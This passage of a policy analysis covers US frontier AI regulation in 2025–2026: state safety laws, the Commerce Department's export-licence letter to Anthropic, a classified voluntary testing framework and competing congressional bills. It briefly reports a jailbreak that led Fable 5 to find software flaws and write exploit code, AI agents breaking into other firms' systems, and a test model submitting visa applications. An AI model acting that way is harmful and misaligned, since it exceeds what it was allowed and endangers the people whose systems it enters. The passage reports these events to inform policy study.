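Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer can comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires outside audits at least as strict as the state's. New York's equivalent provision covers only incident reports. Congress could still override both states' laws.

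| Bill | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Outside audits | Outcome | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | $1 million | Planned from 2030; legislators removed them | Signed September 2025 | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | In the first draft; legislators removed them | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | New York State Senate; MultiState |
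| Utah HB 286 | 15 days | $1 million, then $3 million | None | Died in the House, March 2026 | Utah Legislature; BillTrack50 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly from 2028 | Signed July 2026 | Illinois General Assembly; National Law Review (2026) |

### Why the same two numbers keep appearing

All four bills set the thresholds at 10^26 FLOP of compute and $500 million in revenue, with the minor difference that Utah's uses "at least" instead of "more than". The two thresholds have separate origins, and neither came from a study of the level at which danger begins.

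The compute threshold goes back to Biden's executive order. By 2025 it was familiar, because developers had measured their training compute against it for a federal reporting duty. A legislator who chose another figure would have had to defend that choice.

The revenue test is newer. It entered SB 53 in the late amendments of 2025, as a concession to the bill's opponents. New York legislators had passed a different test, which applied to anyone who had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A start-up that raises billions and spends them on training, but sells almost nothing, would have been a large developer under New York's first test and is not one under California's. The revenue test does count affiliates' income, so a big company can't avoid it by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. When Hochul insisted on California's wording, New York adopted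 a compromise reached in Sacramento with California's trade groups.

Using the same numbers and definitions in all three laws also weakened the administration's main complaint about state laws, that they formed a patchwork. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had said this of SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard, since developers release the same models everywhere. Large companies that expected some regulation also had reason to prefer uniform rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the New York law after the governor had brought it into line with California's, while asking for a federal law.

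The states' shared threshold may not last. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions. If California changes its threshold, the other states will keep the old one until their own legislators act.

### Copying, learning and bargaining

Diffusion, political scientists' term for the spread of a policy from one government to another, explains the texts of these bills very well but hardly explains why some passed and others failed. Fiefia copied the same California model as New York and Illinois did, with the same thresholds, and the bill failed. Copying gives a legislator a draft with most of the technical arguments already settled, but the bill still needs enough political support to pass.

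Learning is a stronger claim. It means that legislators adopt a policy because they have seen it work elsewhere, and these legislators had almost no results to look at. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, after Hochul had made the New York deal and less than four weeks before Fiefia's committee voted. California's first public summary of safety incidents is not due until 2027. Illinois legislators had less than five months of experience to look at, none of it with audits, because no state had ever required a frontier developer to undergo one. They may have learned something about politics, such as that a governor could sign a frontier bill without the companies leaving the state, but they could not have learned whether the rules made anybody safer.

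Negotiated agreement is a better explanation, at least for the first two states, California and New York. Sponsors had seen SB 1047 vetoed, and companies faced the prospect of a stricter bill each year, so both sides made concessions and both states passed a law. These cases also support the prediction that a compute threshold passes only when a former opponent gains from it. In California, the gains were an exemption for companies below $500 million and relief from audits. In New York, companies gained a uniform rule in place of a harsher one.

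In Utah, nobody bargained. The official who spoke to Fiefia reportedly told him there was nothing he could do to satisfy the official, and the word "unfixable" implies much the same. Sabatier and Weible would have expected this, because instead of settling, the White House could seek a federal law that would override every state at once. Utah's leaders also valued good relations with a president of their own party, while Hochul and Newsom had no such relationship to protect. This fits the failures in other Republican-led states too, though it can't explain why Republicans in Illinois voted for a stricter bill than Utah's. They were in the minority and couldn't stop the bill, and voting for it carried little political risk.

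Illinois fits the bargaining account less well, because the final text contains the audit duty that companies had twice removed before. Developers still got familiar definitions and a delay until 2028. Freeman Mathis & Gary describes the audit clause as still contentious among some industry groups when the bill passed. That opposition is weaker than the united opposition from the largest developers that would refute the business-power prediction. The companies will not know what the audits cost until they have to pay for one.

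## US executive branch, May to December 2026: a licence requirement imposed by letter

On May 21, 2026, the day the Illinois Senate passed its audit bill, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI hours before it was due. The order would have set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the strongest models before release. Trump signed a softer version on June 2. On June 12, the Commerce Department went much further than either version, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models.

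### A review that shrank from 90 days to 30

The alarm had begun in April, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Fortune (2026) traces the planned order to that model. By early May, the administration was reportedly considering a compulsory review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Some officials compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator, but Tech Policy Press notes that even the May draft ruled out using the order to create a licence.

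Technology executives objected anyway. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president on the day of the signing, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Semafor reports that they found allies on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff, and that OpenAI supported the order. Axios's *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Both accounts are plausible, since a president who already dislikes regulation is easier to lobby against it.

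Lobbying changed little in the draft executive order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to the leaked draft. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable differences. The government would get up to 30 days with a model instead of 90 (some in the industry had wanted 14), and the drafters of the scheme would also have to consult the commerce secretary.

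The signed order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has no compute threshold. It tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that this kind of capability threshold would be more accurate but harder to set. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give officials early access, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before the public. The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to those partners, so the public could wait longer.

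Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this only stops officials from treating the order as a source of licensing power. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which already included the Commerce Department's power to require export licences.

### Eighteen days in June

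On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to approved partners who would use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

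The export restriction also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

On June 26, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick reserving the right to adjust the licence requirements. Fable 5, the version that ordinary customers used, remained unavailable.

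OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, the same day, but only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A legal analysis on Mondaq quotes the developer's explanation without naming the company. The developer said it had shown the government what the models could do and had limited the release at the government's request, which it called a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks. OpenAI had backed the May order, so it might have cooperated without any threat, but it had also just seen what happened to a rival that released first.

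Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

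In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for government tests. A company can ordinarily drop such promises, but Anthropic could lose its licence-free status if it broke the ones in Lutnick's letter.

### What set it off

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report before Lutnick sent the letter. The seriousness of the finding and officials' initial response to it are both disputed.

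According to Sacks, who gave the administration's side, the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said the government had offered only verbal evidence (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

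Anthropic later tested the claim. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it named, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless coding requests. The government never published this much detail, but Anthropic is the company with the most to gain from this account. The company also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

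Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another explanation, that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

Politics may also have played a part. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But Commerce settled within three weeks on terms Anthropic could accept, which is hard to reconcile with a plan simply to punish the company.

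Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office, took questions from a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. The department has published no evaluation that would settle the dispute.

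### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS can send these letters without publishing a draft rule or inviting comment, and had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that, unlike licence applications, such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

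Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that act, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach another country's military intelligence service. BIS summarises this section as covering Burma, China, Russia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. Justifying the June letter under these provisions takes three steps, and lawyers have questioned each one.

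| Step in the argument | Support for it | Difficulty | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export law can control an AI model | Section 4817 covers emerging technology | Commerce did not name any controlled item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use | Mondaq |
| Letting a foreigner use the model is an export | Releasing technology to a foreigner counts as an export, even on American soil | Users never receive the model itself | Mondaq; Rozenshtein |
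| Every foreign national needs a licence | A foreign intelligence service might use the models for cyberattacks | Section 744.22 is limited to particular countries | Mondaq; BIS |

The second step was the newest. The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 had covered model weights, which let anyone who holds them run their own copy of a model. Fable customers instead send questions over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Companies had relied on BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 for the view that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, a change that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

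Commerce could answer that access eventually gives away the technology, because users can copy a model by distillation, which means training another model on its replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct, slowly and imperfectly, a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

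Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a model's answer to a question about building a cyber weapon might itself be controlled. That could justify a rule about dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters failed to stop those answers, so this argument also depends on the disputed jailbreak.

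On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in Section 4817, and whether other models, including open ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was required. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide whether using a model is an export.

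### The case for a letter, and the case against

The best argument for acting by letter is speed, because a published regulation takes months and nobody can take back a hacking ability after it has spread. Hoefer criticizes the process but thinks a government may reasonably decide that it can't wait for certainty. A letter also limits the damage from a mistake, because it affects one company and officials can withdraw it in days.

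Hoefer distinguishes two tests that a government might use. Under an incremental test, the government considers whether a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic relied on this test in its defence, and if Anthropic's results are right, blocking Fable 5 achieved little. Under a capability test, the government considers only whether the model has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. This test is easier to apply, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Lutnick did not say in his letter which test Commerce had used, so other developers could not tell whether their models were next.

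Nationality was also a poor guide to the risk. If the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign spy, but the letter did not restrict Americans. It did restrict Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem. Kimi K2.7 could produce the same exploit, so requiring a licence for Anthropic's models would not have kept that ability from anyone abroad.

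The two sides disagree more about how the government should use the power to block a model than about the power itself. Anthropic says the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to write the standards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

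Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward under the voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they ignored the path in the June order. A developer can still refuse to take part, but it now risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

### A framework outsiders can't read

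The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of August 1 and announced it two days later. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that the White House declined to release the framework itself even though it is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House also didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only the most advanced American models.

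Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secrecy hides very little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the scheme mainly gives the government a head start in cyberattack and defence, which it would naturally keep private. Safety advocates reply that nobody would accept secret tests for medicines or cars. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions to accept AI's high-stakes outputs.

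Classifying the test questions is sensible, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn what worries the government. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as what officials may do when a model alarms them. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

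### An accord and a task force

Over the summer, AI agents from several companies broke into other firms' systems, and pressure on the White House grew. On September 29, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, did not sign.

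Each signatory promised four layers of protection: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

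The outside check goes further than the Illinois audit, which tests a company against its own framework, because the assessor is supposed to find out whether the controls work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes a promise to use an external "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire a firm to test its models and never commission an audit. The text acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense.

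On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Under its charter, the group must review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials said the industry would still take the lead in managing the risks. Clayton had already rejected a pause in development and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

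The group adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day clock ending on February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. The leaders commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon took charge of a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

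Trump cancelled a reporting requirement on the first day of his second term. Twenty-one months later, officials were building another reporting system, but no rule required anyone to use it.

### Did June fit the theory?

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicted that licensing would advance only after a focusing event and a change of venue. At first sight, the events of June 2026 confirm this. Congress had never voted on a licence requirement for frontier models and the president had just disclaimed one, but the Commerce Department imposed one within days of an alarming report.

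Both halves of the prediction hold only loosely. The event was a private report that reached officials before the public knew of it. Under the test proposed earlier, officials should have mentioned the event when they acted, but Lutnick gave no reason. Sacks did cite the jailbreak, but as a former adviser. The venue, BIS, was hardly new to the subject, since it had written a licence rule for model weights in January 2025, and supporters of licensing had not taken their cause there. In Baumgartner and Jones's cases, defeated groups look for a friendlier institution, whereas in June officials used the quickest legal power they had.

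The reversal fits the theory worse. Baumgartner and Jones expect a burst of change to settle into a new arrangement, as federal crime spending did after 1968, but the licence requirement lasted 18 days. Few officials or interest groups had a stake in keeping it, because it rested on a general export law and an existing office, and Congress had created no dedicated agency or budget for it.

Kingdon's theory explains the June letter less well. Specialists had spent three years discussing licences based on safety standards, and Congress was considering export controls on remote access, but the letter followed neither plan. It required a licence for one company's models, was prompted by a disputed jailbreak and relied on military intelligence rules, a combination close to something nobody had proposed.

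The business-power prediction still holds, because developers did not face the burden together. In May, Musk and Zuckerberg helped delay a mild scheme that OpenAI supported, and its review period was shortened before Trump signed the scheme. In June, one company lost its best product while its largest rival cooperated with the government.

The threat of a licence requirement may still influence developers now that the requirement has been lifted, because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose it and Kessler told Congress that companies know this. If developers now routinely submit models for review because of what happened in June, the letter has had a lasting effect. That is hard for outsiders to measure, because the White House has not published the framework or disclosed which models have gone through it.

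## Congress, June to December 2026: competing bills on audits and pre-release review

On June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump signed his voluntary order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bind every large frontier developer. By December its safety rules had become a separate bill with several rivals, and Congress had passed none of these bills.

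The June draft combined those rules with provisions on jobs, cybersecurity and research. It covered companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue that had trained a frontier model (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In exchange for binding federal duties, it would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years. Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attacked it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI wrote that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

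The sponsors responded by splitting the draft. On July 23 they introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with stronger audits and a narrower limit on state law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that supports mandatory audits, had criticised the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

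The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
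| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment |

The spending test, like the one New York legislators first passed, would cover start-ups that spend billions on training but still have revenue below the states' $500 million threshold.

The yearly audit, like the Illinois one, checks whether a company follows its own framework. The federal bill would add a minimum standard by giving Commerce 180 days to write requirements that every framework must meet.

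An IVO would have the harder task of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. It would report to the company and to Commerce at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to judge the explanation. This duty would begin a year after Commerce licenses the first IVO with room for a client, so it would never take effect if nobody qualified. To attract assessors, the bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

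The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. There is no agreed way to make that comparison, and simply multiplying probability by size would permit large risks. For example, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion accident would pass, because its expected loss is $10 billion.

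The incident rules are stricter than California's, because the theft of a model or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had little room to argue that it didn't have to report July's Hugging Face attack.

Fines would also be much larger. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each additional day counts as a new violation, so a company that went a year without a required audit could owe $365 million. In Illinois, a first missed audit would cost at most $1 million. But Commerce could only raise the bill's thresholds, not lower them. If smaller models proved dangerous, as Governor Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, only Congress could extend the law to them.

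### An emergency brake with a time limit

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending danger of a catastrophe, measured by the same casualty and damage figures as in the Illinois law. The procedure has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
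2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must justify the order there and decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on new findings. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington.

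A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 135 days before the secretary had to consider a renewal. During the provisional order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. Anyone who broke an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

The bill makes this power the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, Commerce could not have used that ground for its June letter to Anthropic, which came with no written findings, hearing or expiry date. Officials could still have cited another ground, such as the risk of export to a foreign military.

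The FRONTIER Act provides licences only for assessors, not for models, so a developer may release a model without waiting for approval.

### Bills that go further

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Several would give the government a say before a model is released or even trained.

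In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, introduced a forerunner of the 2026 bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day.

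The American AI Security Act would require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency before release. Trump's June order also allows a review of up to 30 days, but only for developers that volunteer. A waiting period gives officials time to find a problem and warn the company, but it amounts to a licence only if they can also refuse to allow the release.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to promote the AI Kill Switch Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any harm occurred. A shutdown duty does little about models whose weights are already public, the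 problem that led California legislators to narrow a similar duty in SB 1047.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The pause uses the EU's threshold, which is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it would cover models that companies already sell.

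The definition of superintelligence may also cover existing models. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's models showed that they could enter secured systems without authorisation in July. Whether the definition covers them would depend largely on how many of the criteria a system had to meet.

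| Bill | Who could stop a model, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, if the developer refuses testing | Not enacted |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency reviews for 30 days before release | Not enacted |
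| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents | Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself, through a pause and a permanent ban | In committee in both chambers |

Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

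### From the Hugging Face attack to the elections

Public opinion favoured regulation before the summer's incidents. In a survey early in the year, cited by Hendrix, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The main proposal, the Obernolte-Trahan draft, was also public a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

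The incidents raised the subject's priority in Congress. On September 16, Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. As of September 28, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs from AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

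In November, Democrats won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Trahan concluded that candidates who promised rules on AI won.

The poll is weaker evidence than that, because its question combined AI with data centres. Landes points out that voters who passed local measures against data centres mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A person who opposes a nearby data centre may have no view on audits. Consistent with this, the Senate's first step after the election was to vote 73 to 25, on November 9, to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for electricity customers.

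Another scandal then drew attention to chips, and members of both parties pressed to add stricter controls on chip exports to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Supporters of frontier safety rules also had a popular cause, but they had no such bill to attach it to.

### What $117 million bought

Two networks of political groups funded by the technology industry fought over AI policy during the campaign. Public First, which Anthropic helped fund, favours stricter rules. Leading the Future, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed, wants light federal regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

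| Network | Spent | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The two groups competed most directly in a June primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost. Public First did better with Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a seat in the House.

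Leading the Future's largest general-election expenditure, more than $4.1 million, backed Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the Republicans Public First backed also lost, while it did better with Democrats. Candidates' parties seem to explain the results better than their positions on AI, since it was a very good year for Democrats.

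The money may have mattered more as a threat to sitting members. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety. If so, Bores's defeat in June was a warning to them, and Graham's defeat in November weakened that warning. In September, Brockman had already backed out of donating a further $25 million.

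### What preemption is worth

The two networks disagreed most sharply over whether a federal law should override state ones. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the Act's targets. States would keep their laws on children's safety, government purchasing and how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could enforce the federal rules in court.

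In one respect the July bill gave companies more than the June draft, because its limit on states had no three-year expiry. The limit was also broader than the bill's own federal requirements. Its clause on incident reports covers any AI model, while the federal duty to report covers only models above 10^26 FLOP. A state could not use a law aimed at smaller developers to require incident reports from them, even though no federal rule would apply.

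The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws with a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. CCIA also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act would displace very few of them, so most of the savings would require a much broader ban on state laws.

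State laws are the only binding American rules on frontier models, and advocates can return to state legislatures for more if Congress does nothing. Preemption could take away both the existing laws and that option. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First, called the June draft's restriction on states "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

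Preemption is therefore the only major concession that supporters of regulation can offer companies in return for audits and emergency powers. Each strict state law makes preemption more valuable to companies, so supporters can ask for more in return. The Illinois audit requirement gave developers another reason to want a federal law, but campaigners would be reluctant to trade that requirement away.

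### Two readings of the companies' support

On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* calls this the company's first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess developers' work. Two years earlier, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which also required audits.

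A sceptic would see a trade of federal oversight for relief from state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House for such relief in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. The FRONTIER Act, as it stood when Lehane spoke, offered similar relief in return for compulsory duties. Brockman had funded a network that campaigned for a national framework, and the trade groups that welcomed the June draft did so when its preemption of state laws was broadest.

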